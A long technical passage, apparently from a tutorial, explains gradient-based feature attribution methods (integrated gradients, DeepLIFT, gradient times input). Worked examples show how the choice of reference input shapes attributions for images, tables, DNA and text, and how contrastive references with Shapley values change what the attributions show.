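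For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, with a reference of 0, the slope is 0 over the first ten units and 1 over the last two. The average slope is 1/6, and 12 × 1/6 = 2, which equals the change in score. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In the network with two inputs, both slopes are 1 until the inputs reach ½, so each input contributes ½.

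A computer cannot usually solve the integral exactly, so it takes m evenly spaced points and averages the slopes at those points:

a_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, and the formula is gradient times difference. More steps bring the result for ReLU(x − 10) closer to the correct value of 2:

| Steps | Attribution of x |
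|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.04 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, though their highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the true change every time and adding steps if the two differ too much.

A smoother model can need far fewer steps. The weather tool *GNN-VIEW* uses 4 by default. On the 50 predictions with the largest errors, the attributions added up to a median of 96% of the change in the forecast, although the gap sometimes exceeded 5%. Its developers suggest 8 steps on faster hardware. For the precipitation forecast during Hurricane Laura, 4 steps accounted for 98.8% of the change and 64 steps for 99.99%. A matching total is some evidence that the attributions are accurate, but it isn't proof, because errors in individual attributions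 can cancel.

The points on the line also need equal weight. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that completeness generally fails if the weights are unequal. Gradient times difference is the extreme case because it puts all the weight on the end of the path.

Two complete methods can still divide the score differently among the inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret's example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (4, 4) the score is 16. Gradient times input splits it into 12 and 4, and integrated gradients from zero splits it into 10 and 6. At (1.5, 1.5) the score is 6. Gradient times input splits it into 4.5 and 1.5, and integrated gradients splits it into 2.5 and 3.5.

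Integrated gradients ranks the two inputs in opposite orders at two points where the slopes are identical, which Srinivas and Fleuret find counter-intuitive. The order changes because integrated gradients describes how the score built up from zero, and x₂ added more over the first stretch. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can, in general, both account for the whole score and depend only on which linear piece of the function the input lies in. In this example, the gradient-times-input attributions add up to the change in score but differ from those of integrated gradients, so a correct total does not show that the two methods give the same attributions.

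### Replacing the slope inside the network

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule corrects the slope with a single backward pass. It first runs the reference input and the input to explain through the network, recording the value of every unit for each. The backward pass multiplies by the weights as backpropagation does, but at each nonlinear function it replaces the slope with a ratio of finite differences, the change in the function's output from the reference divided by the change in its input. When the change in the function's input is close to zero, the rule uses the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a tiny number. Finally, the rule multiplies the result for each input value by x_i − x′_i.

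As x goes from 0 to 12 in ReLU(x − 10), the ReLU's input rises from −10 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The ratio of output change to input change is 2/12 = 1/6, and multiplying it by the change in x gives an attribution of 12 × 1/6 = 2. As x goes from 0 to 2 in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½. The two minus signs in the function cancel, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

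The rule also works for the altered toy network. The number entering the first hidden unit's ReLU rises from −2 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio of the changes is 1/3. This shrinks the attributions from 12 and −3 to 4 and −1, which add up to the actual change in score of 3. Integrated gradients gives the same two attributions, because the unit is on for the last third of the path. The two methods agree in any network with one hidden layer, because the number entering each unit changes at a constant rate along the path.

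In deeper networks the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that always give the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a zero reference, the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the slopes of the whole function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on how a network is built.

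Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was nevertheless a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients in most of their experiments. The exception was an LSTM, a sequence-processing network that multiplies the outputs of units together. The version of the rule they used is not complete for such products, and they advise against using it in networks that contain them.

Both methods require the user to choose the reference. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, both give an attribution of 2 with a reference of 0, 1 with a reference of 11, and −8 with a reference of 20. Each number is exactly the change in output from that reference, so checking the total doesn't show which reference the user should have chosen. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice critical and say it should rely on knowledge of the subject. They advise asking what one wants to measure differences against. With 11 as the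 reference, gradient times difference is also exact, because the unit stays on from 11 to 12.

### Do the attributions hold for part of the input?

Completeness concerns the effect of setting every feature to zero at once, but users often want to know about only a few features, such as the pixels of one object. Ancona and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the sum of their attributions equals the drop in the score when those n features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion satisfies the property for n = 1 by definition.

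No list of attributions can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if the features interact. In the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to zero lowers the score by 1, so each would need an attribution of 1. Setting both to zero also lowers the score by 1, so the two attributions would have to add up to 1, not 2. Ancona and colleagues use this kind of conflict to prove that the methods they consider, including gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n only if the model is linear, in which case they all give the same attributions.

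This holds for the methods as a group, but some of them can be right for a curved function if its features do not interact. For x₁² + x₂², occlusion and integrated gradients give contributions of x₁² and x₂², which are correct for every set of features, while gradient times input gives twice those values.

The experiment with random groups of pixels measured how far real networks are from this ideal. For each input, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of features at each set size, from a single feature to about 80% of them, and correlated the drop in the score when each set was removed with the sum of its attributions. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per data set. To remove a feature, they set all three values of a pixel to zero in colour images and the whole word vector to zero in text. They had scaled the images to run from −1 to 1, so setting a pixel to zero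 in a handwritten digit made it mid-grey, not black like the background.

The networks ranged from small digit classifiers with four different nonlinear functions to Inception V3, and included two networks that classified film reviews. The results depended on the network and on the size of the set:

- For small sets, occlusion predicted the drop best, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew.
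- For large sets, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were the better choice, because they capture more of the joint effect of many features.
- Gradient times input came closest to occlusion on the small tanh network already mentioned.
- On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave the same result, with almost perfect correlation at nearly every set size. Each word contributed almost independently of the others, so the network was close to linear.

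An image of a handwritten zero shows the trade-off between single features and groups. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. Removing one pixel from the middle hardly changed the score, but removing many together did. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in order of attribution, occlusion's ranking changed the score faster at first, but the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect after about 20 pixels.

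The correlation in this experiment measures whether the attributions are in the right proportion to one another, not whether their amounts are right. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 would leave the correlation unchanged, so a method could have a high correlation even if its total were as far off as the fireboat's. The test is therefore enough for ranking features but not for determining how much each one contributed to the change in score.

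### When is one gradient enough?

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, list the terms that a first-order estimate leaves out, starting with the curvature along each feature and the interaction between each pair of features. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient-times-input products add up to 2, and adding the missing interaction term of −1 gives the correct change in score, 1.

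Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, turn this into a theorem about attribution methods in general. They consider any method that is complete, gives zero to features without influence, and gives a sum of two models the sum of their attributions. For a smooth model, each such method equals gradient times difference plus a remainder. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and small changes to the model cause only limited changes to the attributions, the size of the remainder is at most

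L × d × M / 2

where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the score, and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. For a linear model, M is 0 and all these methods agree.

The guarantee is weak for image networks, since d/2 is 75,264 for an input of 150,528 values. ReLU networks also have sharp corners, where the curvature is undefined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau handle these by rounding the corners slightly, but M grows as the rounded function gets closer to the original. Hesse and colleagues measured differences of 79% to 98% on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau's claim that common methods behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks is not true in general.

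Gradient times input takes little compute and can still be good enough for ranking features. *GNN-VIEW* tested it on 50 random forecasts and the 50 with the largest errors. The test set the inputs with the highest attributions to their training averages, which are zero in the model's scaled data, and measured how much the forecast changed. It compared this with the change from removing inputs at random or by magnitude. Gradient times input performed well, so the GNN-VIEW tool offers it for a quick overview and integrated gradients for more accurate attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues drew a similar conclusion for handwritten digits, where saturation and threshold errors seemed to be uncommon.

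Researchers may choose gradient times input to save computation even when they know its contributions don't always add up to the change in score. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) traces the contributions of hidden units back to the input. It notes that integrated gradients is complete and avoids saturation, and that gradient times input has neither advantage, but it uses gradient times input for all its input maps because integration takes more computation.

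## What a value of zero stands for in images, tables, DNA and text

Whoever prepares a data set chooses what zero means. Zero is black in some image data sets and mid-grey in others. Gradient times input compares the input with zero in both cases, so its attributions depend on the encoding even when the predictions don't.

The three-feature model f = 4a + 2b + c shows how much can change. Suppose its inputs are the brightness of three pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. At (0.5, 1, 1) the score is 5 and the attributions are 2, 2 and 1. Now subtract 0.5 from every input, so that black becomes −0.5 and white 0.5, and add 3.5 to the score to compensate:

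f = 4a + 2b + c + 3.5, at the input a = 0, b = 0.5, c = 0.5

The score is still 5 and the slopes are still 4, 2 and 1, but the attributions are now 0, 1 and 0.5. Feature a, the first pixel, was tied for the largest attribution and now has none. Zero now means mid-grey, and that pixel is mid-grey, so replacing it with mid-grey would change nothing. The total has dropped from 5 to 1.5 because an all-mid-grey image scores 3.5. To get 2, 2 and 1 back, the user has to subtract −0.5, the new value of black, from each input before multiplying by the slope.

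Published experiments on handwritten digits also differ in what zero represents. Shrikumar and colleagues chose a reference of zeros in 2017 because the background of their digit images was zero. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images from −1 to 1, which makes zero mid-grey. Gradient times input gives every background pixel an attribution of zero under the first encoding. Under the second, a background pixel has the value −1, so its attribution is the negative of its gradient, which can be large.

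This difference affects what an experiment can find. For example, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of Ancona and colleagues' handwritten zero. An empty middle is plausible evidence for a zero, since most other digits have strokes there. With a black reference, those pixels would have had attributions of exactly zero, whatever the network had learned about them.

A common way to preprocess colour photographs is to subtract the average red, green and blue values of the training images, which makes zero a dull brownish grey. A black pixel then has negative values and can get a large attribution.

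### Units don't matter, but the zero point does

Changing only the units of an input does not affect gradient times input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every value is 255 times as large and every slope is 255 times as small, so the products stay the same. Plain gradients, by contrast, change with the units but not with the zero point.

Temperature scales differ in both respects. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a patient's risk score for every degree Celsius of body temperature, and the patient has a mild fever of 38°C:

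| Scale | Value | Slope | Value × slope | Attribution with 37°C as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 38 | 2 | 76 | 2 |
| Fahrenheit | 100.4 | 1.11 | 111.6 | 2 |
| Kelvin | 311.15 | 2 | 622.3 | 2 |

The patient and the prediction are the same in every row, but the contribution of temperature ranges from 76 to 622.3 because 0°C, 0°F and 0 K are different temperatures. None of them is a possible body temperature, so none of the three products has much medical meaning.

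In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list a property called affine scale invariance, which requires that a feature's attribution not depend on its units or zero point. They also use Celsius and Fahrenheit as their example. In their definition, the reference changes scale together with the input and the model. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states explicitly that the attributions stay the same if the input and the reference are still the same absolute temperatures. The last column of the table meets this condition because 37°C becomes 98.6°F and 310.15 K. Gradient times input can't meet it because its reference is the number zero on every scale.

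### Two networks with the same predictions and different maps

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how changing the zero point affects a range of methods. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, making black −1 and white 0.

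The second network required no training. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b its bias. If every image changes by a fixed amount m, replacing the bias with b − w·m cancels the change:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The two networks are identical after this step, so they have the same weights, slopes and 98.3% accuracy. The 3.5 added to the three-feature model served the same purpose.

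The two networks still had different gradient-times-input maps. In the second encoding, a white pixel has the value 0, so the strokes of the digit get no attribution. Each background pixel has the value −1, so its attribution is the negative of its gradient.

Kindermans and colleagues also tried shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. In one, m was a picture of a checkerboard, and in another it was a hand-drawn cat. The attribution methods gave these results:

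| Method | Maps after subtracting 1 from every pixel | Maps after adding a checkerboard or cat |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed |
| Basic LRP | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | Same | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

Plain gradient maps do not change under any of these shifts, because the slopes are equal. PatternAttribution derives its reference from how the inputs vary with a unit's output across the data, which adding a constant does not affect. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gave stable maps only when the method it averaged was stable.

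The two rows for integrated gradients differ because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the smallest pixel value in the shifted data. The black reference therefore moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits, while the reference of zeros stayed at 0, which was black before the shift and white after it. The black reference also fails under a checkerboard shift, because a single smallest value cannot match a shift that differs between pixels.

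They built the cat to produce a particular map. If s is the picture that the map should show, the shift has to satisfy (x + m) × slope = s at every pixel, which gives

m = s / slope − x

They limited this shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Even so, a cat appeared in the maps of every method in the table except PatternAttribution. Kindermans and colleagues concluded that the other methods attribute incorrectly, and proposed that any reliable method should be unaffected by input changes that do not affect the model's predictions.

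*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the comparison was unfair, because the black reference moved with the data and the reference of zeros did not. After the same offset was added to the zeros, the explanation matched the original one. Simple algebra extends this result to every fixed shift, including the cat. If both the input and the reference change by m, their difference is

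(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

and the slopes between the two shifted points equal those between the original points. Gradient times difference and integrated gradients therefore give exactly the same attributions as before.

The algebra also explains why the cat appeared. The second network's all-zero reference corresponds to the image −m in the original encoding. This is a white image for the uniform shift and a faint negative of a cat for the cat shift. The cat is visible in the attribution map because the map shows the differences between the digit and that negative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can change the reference without noticing, but only weak evidence that the methods calculate something wrongly.

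This can easily happen with gradient times input, because the user never enters a reference and so has nothing to shift. Kindermans and colleagues point out that anyone would spot a cat in the map of a digit, but a similar distortion in audio or text could go unnoticed. They also say that many of the methods would have passed if normalising the data had undone the shift, though they do not consider this a general solution.

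The experiment is still a model for related tests. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines what happens to gradients when someone rewrites a network's parameters without changing its outputs, and describes the shifted-digit experiment as the input-side counterpart of this test.

### Black balls and fatal blood sugar

Gradient times input always gives a feature with the value zero an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, with black encoded as 0. The attribution map will never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognises it.

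*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same effect in a photograph of a killer whale. With a black reference, integrated gradients did not highlight the black parts of the animal. Any other constant colour causes the same problem, because the method then does not highlight pixels of that colour. For a network whose pixel values run from −1 to 1, gradient times input could highlight the black ball but not a mid-grey elephant. This is one reason people have tried blurred, random and averaged references.

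In a medical thought experiment from the same article, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, even though it is the reason the model predicts danger.

Low values above zero can also get misleading attributions. Suppose the model calculates the risk as |g − 100| / 10, where g is the blood sugar level in milligrams per decilitre. At g = 40 the risk is 6 and the slope is −0.1, so gradient times input gives 40 × (−0.1) = −4, which makes a dangerously low level appear protective. The −4 is the correct difference from the risk of 10 at zero, but no doctor would ask for that comparison. With a normal level of 100 as the reference, the attribution is (40 − 100) × (−0.1) = 6, the whole risk. With the same reference, the attribution for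 the patient with a level of zero is 10.

Estimating the uncertainty of an attribution would not expose the problem. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) studies models that give a probability distribution for each prediction instead of a single number, and derives a distribution for each integrated-gradients attribution. If a feature equals its reference value, its attribution and the variance of that attribution are both zero, so the fatal blood sugar level would appear as a contribution of zero with no uncertainty.

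Giving zero attribution to a feature at its reference value is, in a sense, the purpose of a reference. If black really means that nothing is there, a black pixel should get no credit. But Ancona and colleagues explain that the reference has to be a possible input value, because most networks have no way of leaving a feature out. The same number can therefore be either a real measurement or a placeholder for a missing one, and the attribution is zero in both cases.

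Gradient-times-input gives a black pixel, stored as zero, an attribution of zero whether or not the model's output is sensitive to it. A plain gradient map can help distinguish the two cases, since a black pixel may still have a large gradient. Smilkov and colleagues therefore show their maps both with and without multiplying by the image.

### Standardised columns and yes-or-no columns

People often standardise a table's columns before training a network, by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Zero then stands for the column's average, so gradient times input compares each row with an imaginary row that is average in every column.

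Sundararajan and Najmi predict how far diabetes will progress in a year from a data set of 442 patients and ten columns, including age, body mass index and blood pressure. Only three columns have nonzero weights in their linear model, and its intercept of 154.15 is close to the average outcome in the data. This is expected because each column has an average of zero, and a linear regression predicts the average outcome for the average patient. The products of coefficients and values therefore explain how a patient's prediction differs from the average one.

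The coefficient for body mass index is 399, so a patient with a value of 0.05 in that column gets a contribution of about 20, and a patient with −0.05 gets about −20. The sign changes at the average, even though the slope is positive for both patients. A negative contribution here means that the patient's below-average body mass index lowers the prediction, not that a higher body mass index would be good for the patient.

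This comparison is usually more useful than one with raw zeros, since nobody has a body mass index or blood pressure of zero. With raw columns, a feature with a high average can dominate every patient's attributions, as body temperature did with its contribution of 76. But a standardised column gets no attribution for a patient who is exactly average in it, even if the average is unhealthy.

In a yes-or-no column, the choice of which answer to code as 0 can be arbitrary, but it determines which people get a nonzero attribution. Suppose a risk score is 3 points higher for smokers. If the column contains 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, a smoker gets an attribution of 3 and a non-smoker gets 0. If it contains 1 for non-smokers instead, the slope is −3, so a smoker gets 0 and a non-smoker gets −3. The difference between the two people is 3 in both cases.

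When a yes/no column is centred on its average, both answers get a nonzero attribution. If smokers are coded as 1 and 20% of people smoke, zero in the centred column stands for the average, 0.2. With a gradient of 3, a smoker gets an attribution of 2.4 for being 0.8 above the average, and a non-smoker gets −0.6 for being 0.2 below it. No real person has the reference value, but the attributions no longer depend on which answer is labelled 1.

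### One letter out of four

A DNA sequence is written with four letters, A, C, G and T. Networks usually receive it in one-hot form, with four numbers for each position, one per letter. The number for the letter that is present is 1 and the other three are 0, so an A is (1, 0, 0, 0).

Multiplying the gradient by a one-hot encoded DNA sequence removes the slopes of the three absent letters at each position, so the position's attribution is the slope for the letter present. The implicit baseline is (0, 0, 0, 0), a position with no letter, which never occurs in the training data.

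In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues tested gradient times input on simulated 200-letter sequences. The network had to distinguish sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one. In the example they show, DeepLIFT gave high attributions to both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. The zero reference may not be the only cause, because DeepLIFT also replaces slopes with finite differences and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

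One-hot data create a further problem, because the training data cannot fully determine the slopes. The four numbers at a position always add up to 1. Adding a constant to all four weights of a unit and subtracting it from the bias therefore leaves the output for every real sequence unchanged. The first two columns below define three versions of a unit that looks at one position. All three output 3 for an A and 1 for any other letter:

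| Weights for A, C, G, T | Bias | Product for A | Product for C | Difference from base frequencies, A | Difference from base frequencies, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

Gradient times input attributes 1, 0 or −0.5 to a C, depending on the version. Experiments on real sequences can't show which value is right, because the versions differ only on inputs that don't encode DNA.

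Shrikumar and colleagues dealt with this by normalising the weights: they subtracted the average of the four weights from each one and added that average to the bias, which turns the first two versions into the third. An input of zeros then produces the bias of 1.5, which is also the unit's average output over the four letters. Zero now behaves like an even mixture of the four letters, though it still isn't a letter itself. They recommend this step because otherwise some positions could get systematically higher or lower contributions than others.

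The other remedy is a reference that looks more like DNA. In their simulation of 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues drew the background letters A, C, G and T with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and used these four numbers as the reference at every position. For an A and the first set of weights, gradient times difference gives

(1 − 0.3) × 3 + (0 − 0.2) × 1 + (0 − 0.2) × 1 + (0 − 0.3) × 1 = 1.4

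The other two versions of the unit give the same result (last two columns of the table). The reference also adds up to 1, so the four differences add up to 0 and any constant added to all four weights cancels. The unit's average output on background DNA is 1.6, and an A raises it by 1.4, to 3. The slopes of the absent letters now count too, because an absent letter's value of 0 is below its background frequency.

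This reference is still artificial, because no molecule has 0.3 of an A at any position. Shrikumar and colleagues also got sensible results by shuffling each sequence several times, using each shuffled copy as a reference and averaging the attributions. Each copy is a real sequence of letters with the same composition as the original.

One-hot vectors are also common in chemistry. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. The network receives a description of each atom and each pair of atoms, and the reference replaces all of these descriptions with zeros. In their example, the bonded pairs contributed 46% of the score and all the other pairs together contributed −3%. These percentages are relative to a molecule whose atoms have no type. No real molecule matches that description, just as no DNA letter is encoded as four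 zeros.

### Vectors that belong to no word

A language model learns the numbers in its word vectors during training. The usual way to get one attribution per word is to multiply each number in the vector by its slope and add up the products. Ancona and colleagues did this for film reviews, using a vector of 32 numbers for each of the 5,000 most frequent words.

For text, the reference replaces every word's vector with zeros. Although a camera could produce a black image, nobody could type a text that the model would turn into zeros, because generally no word in the vocabulary has this vector.

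Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input but found that it worked well as a baseline. They attribute this to training, which tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In the limit, a word with no importance would have a vector of zeros. On this view, the baseline is a text made up of completely uninformative words.

They used it on a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the attributions agreed with handwritten rules, such as that "how many" signals a numeric answer. The attributions also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, clearly a quirk of the training data. For a translation network, they set all the word vectors to zero except the markers for the start and end of the sentence, so the reference kept the sentence's boundaries but not its content.

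These results show that the zero vector can lead to useful discoveries, but the explanation for its success depends on where training puts the word vectors. The shift that Kindermans and colleagues applied to digits also works here. If the first layer after the word vectors has weights and a bias, adding the same constant vector to every word vector and adjusting the bias to compensate would leave every prediction unchanged. Unimportant words would then cluster around the constant vector instead of zero, so the constant vector would be the better reference and the products of gradient and input would be misleading. The lengths of the vectors for words like "the" and "of" give a rough indication of whether zero is near the uninformative words in a given model. It is also unclear what zero stands for in the values inside a network, where there is no vocabulary to compare them with.

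### When zero is a good choice

Zero is a natural reference when it means that something is absent. For example, it can mean that an investor put no money into a fund or that a day had no rain. In a digit image with a black background, a pixel value of 0 means that the pen did not touch that spot. An all-zero image is therefore an empty page, which is a sensible reference for questions about the digit's strokes.

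Zero is also often close to neutral for the network. Ancona and colleagues found that an input of zeros tends to produce scores near zero, even in networks with biases. If all ten scores of a digit classifier are zero, softmax gives every digit the same probability, 10%. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the score at the reference is near zero. If it is, the attributions of a complete method add up to roughly the input's score, and readers can interpret them without thinking about the reference.

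Sundararajan and colleagues want the reference to contain no signal as well as score near zero. They point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If it were then used as the reference for a photograph of an elephant, traces of the altered photograph could appear in the map. For object recognition, a black image and random noise both meet the no-signal requirement, and the researchers prefer black because it can make the edges in the map cleaner.

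Whether an input of zeros is neutral also depends on the encoding. In the second network of Kindermans and colleagues, an input of zeros is a white image, and it gets the same scores as a white image does in the original network. These scores need not be near zero.

Two quick checks can show whether zero is suitable for a particular model. Running the network on an input of zeros shows whether its output scores are neutral. Undoing the preprocessing on those zeros shows what they represent, such as a black square, a grey square or the average patient. The second check is impossible for one-hot DNA and word vectors, because no letter or word corresponds to the zeros.

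## Using a comparison image as the reference

A reference input can also be a real example, such as another patient's record or a photograph of a different animal. The attributions then divide up the difference in score between the two examples. Such a reference is called contrastive. Unlike a list of zeros, it lets the user see what the input is being compared with.

The three-feature model f = 4a + 2b + c shows where the credit goes. At the input (0.5, 1, 1) its score is 5, and gradient times difference gives these attributions against three comparison examples:

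| Reference (a, b, c) | Score at the reference | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Attribution of c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1, 1) | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| (0.5, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 5 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Feature a has the steepest slope, but its attribution is zero when the reference is (0.5, 1, 0) because its value is 0.5 in both the input and the reference. As with black pixels and a black reference, any feature that has the same value in the input and the reference gets an attribution of zero, however much the model uses it. This holds for gradient times difference, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, since all of them multiply by x_i − x′_i.

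Contrastive references isolate the effect of differences between inputs, but they can miss other features the model relies on. For example, if a lender's model depends heavily on income, an auditor who compares only applicants with equal incomes will always see income contribute zero.

Shared features can still affect the attributions of other features. If the score is x₁x₂, comparing (3, 1) with (3, 0) attributes the whole difference of 3 to x₂. If x₁ is 10 in both examples, the attribution of x₂ is 10. The attribution of x₁ is zero in both comparisons, although x₁ determines the size of x₂'s attribution.

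The input and the reference (1, 0, 1) have the same score. Relative to the reference, feature a lowers the input's score by 2 and feature b raises it by 2. Similarly, two loan applicants could get equal scores for different reasons, and the attributions would show this even though they add up to zero.

### Swapping the two examples

Suppose a photograph of a gazelle scores 6 points higher than a reference photograph of a goat. Swapping the two images changes the score difference from 6 to −6, and every integrated-gradients attribution also changes sign but keeps its size. This is because the difference x_i − x′_i becomes x′_i − x_i, while the average slope stays the same along the straight line between the images, whichever end it starts from.

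Gradient times difference takes its slope from only one end of the line, and swapping the images changes which end that is. For ReLU(x − 10), with the values 12 and 0, the results are:

| Method | 12 explained against 0 | 0 explained against 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 12 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 | −2 |

The slope is 1 at 12 and 0 at 0, so gradient times difference attributes far too much to x in one direction and nothing in the other. If the slopes at the two examples are equal, as they always are in a linear model, swapping the examples flips the sign of the attribution and leaves its size unchanged. Computing the attribution in both directions takes one extra backward pass, and a large mismatch between the two sizes shows that the slopes change between the examples.

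Integrated gradients also has this problem in practice: swapping the input and the reference only approximately negates the attribution, because the usual sum includes the slope at the input but not at the reference. With 100 steps, the attribution is 2.04 in one direction and −1.92 in the other.

The reversal also requires the same score in both directions, such as the gazelle logit for both photographs. Explaining the goat logit for the goat photograph instead would change both the score and the reference.

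### "Why this rather than that?"

Philosophers of science studied comparisons like these long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On his account, a why-question asks why something is the case rather than any of a set of alternatives, and the same words can express different questions in different contexts.

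Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may attribute it to the drought, and a World Health Organization official to the government's failure to stock enough food. Both are causes, but they answer different questions. The drought can explain why India had a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves can explain why the famine happened in India and not in other countries.

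Lipton proposes that explaining a contrast requires citing a cause that is present in one case and has nothing corresponding to it in the other. If Johnson took steroids, this explains why he, rather than a rival who took none, won a race, but not why he won rather than a rival who also took them, even if he could not have won without them.

Gradient times difference has one factor for each part of this condition. The slope shows whether the score responds to the feature, and the difference shows whether the feature distinguishes the two examples. If both runners took steroids, the difference is zero, so the attribution is also zero.

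Lipton doesn't settle what an explanation requires when there are several differences, some of which may have opposing effects. In such cases, attribution methods give each difference a number, such as the −2 and 2 in the comparison with (1, 0, 1). But when features interact, the numbers depend on the method, so they don't fully answer Lipton's question.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) makes another distinction that matters for choosing a comparison. It separates "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", where P and Q both occurred in different cases. Explaining one photograph against another is a question of the second kind, such as why this picture gets a high gazelle score but that one gets a low score.

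Lipton argues that the actual comparison case is usually a stand-in for a hypothetical one. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, we would like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy. We can't observe that world, so we look for someone who resembles him. On this view, the best comparison image would be the same picture, changed only enough to alter the outcome.

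Many questions about models are contrastive, such as when an applicant asks why a neighbour got the loan and they didn't. That is enough for attribution, even though philosophers disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive.

### Choosing whom to compare with

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, based a feature attribution procedure on contrastive explanation. They want the person asking for the explanation to choose references that suit the question, whereas many earlier methods look for a neutral reference that carries no information. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the work submitted.

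They use Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method switches features one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages over all possible orders. For a linear model, the result equals the gradient times the difference between the actual and reference values. Features whose values match the reference also get zero, since switching them changes nothing. The method doesn't require gradients, so it suits their models, which combine many decision trees and have outputs that change in jumps.

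One of the models predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan. It gave a borrower with a high income a score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection if the lender accepts the 15% of applications with the lowest risk. Merrick and Taly explained this score against all applications and then against only the accepted ones, averaging the attributions over each group:

| Reference group | Average score | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
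|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The credit score, income and debt ratio seem to play no part when the application is compared with all applications, but they account for about a third of the difference when it is compared with accepted ones. Merrick and Taly conclude that the usual comparison would have misled people into thinking these features were unimportant for the rejection. In both comparisons, the main reason is that the borrower had recently opened many accounts, which contributed about half of the difference even against the accepted group.

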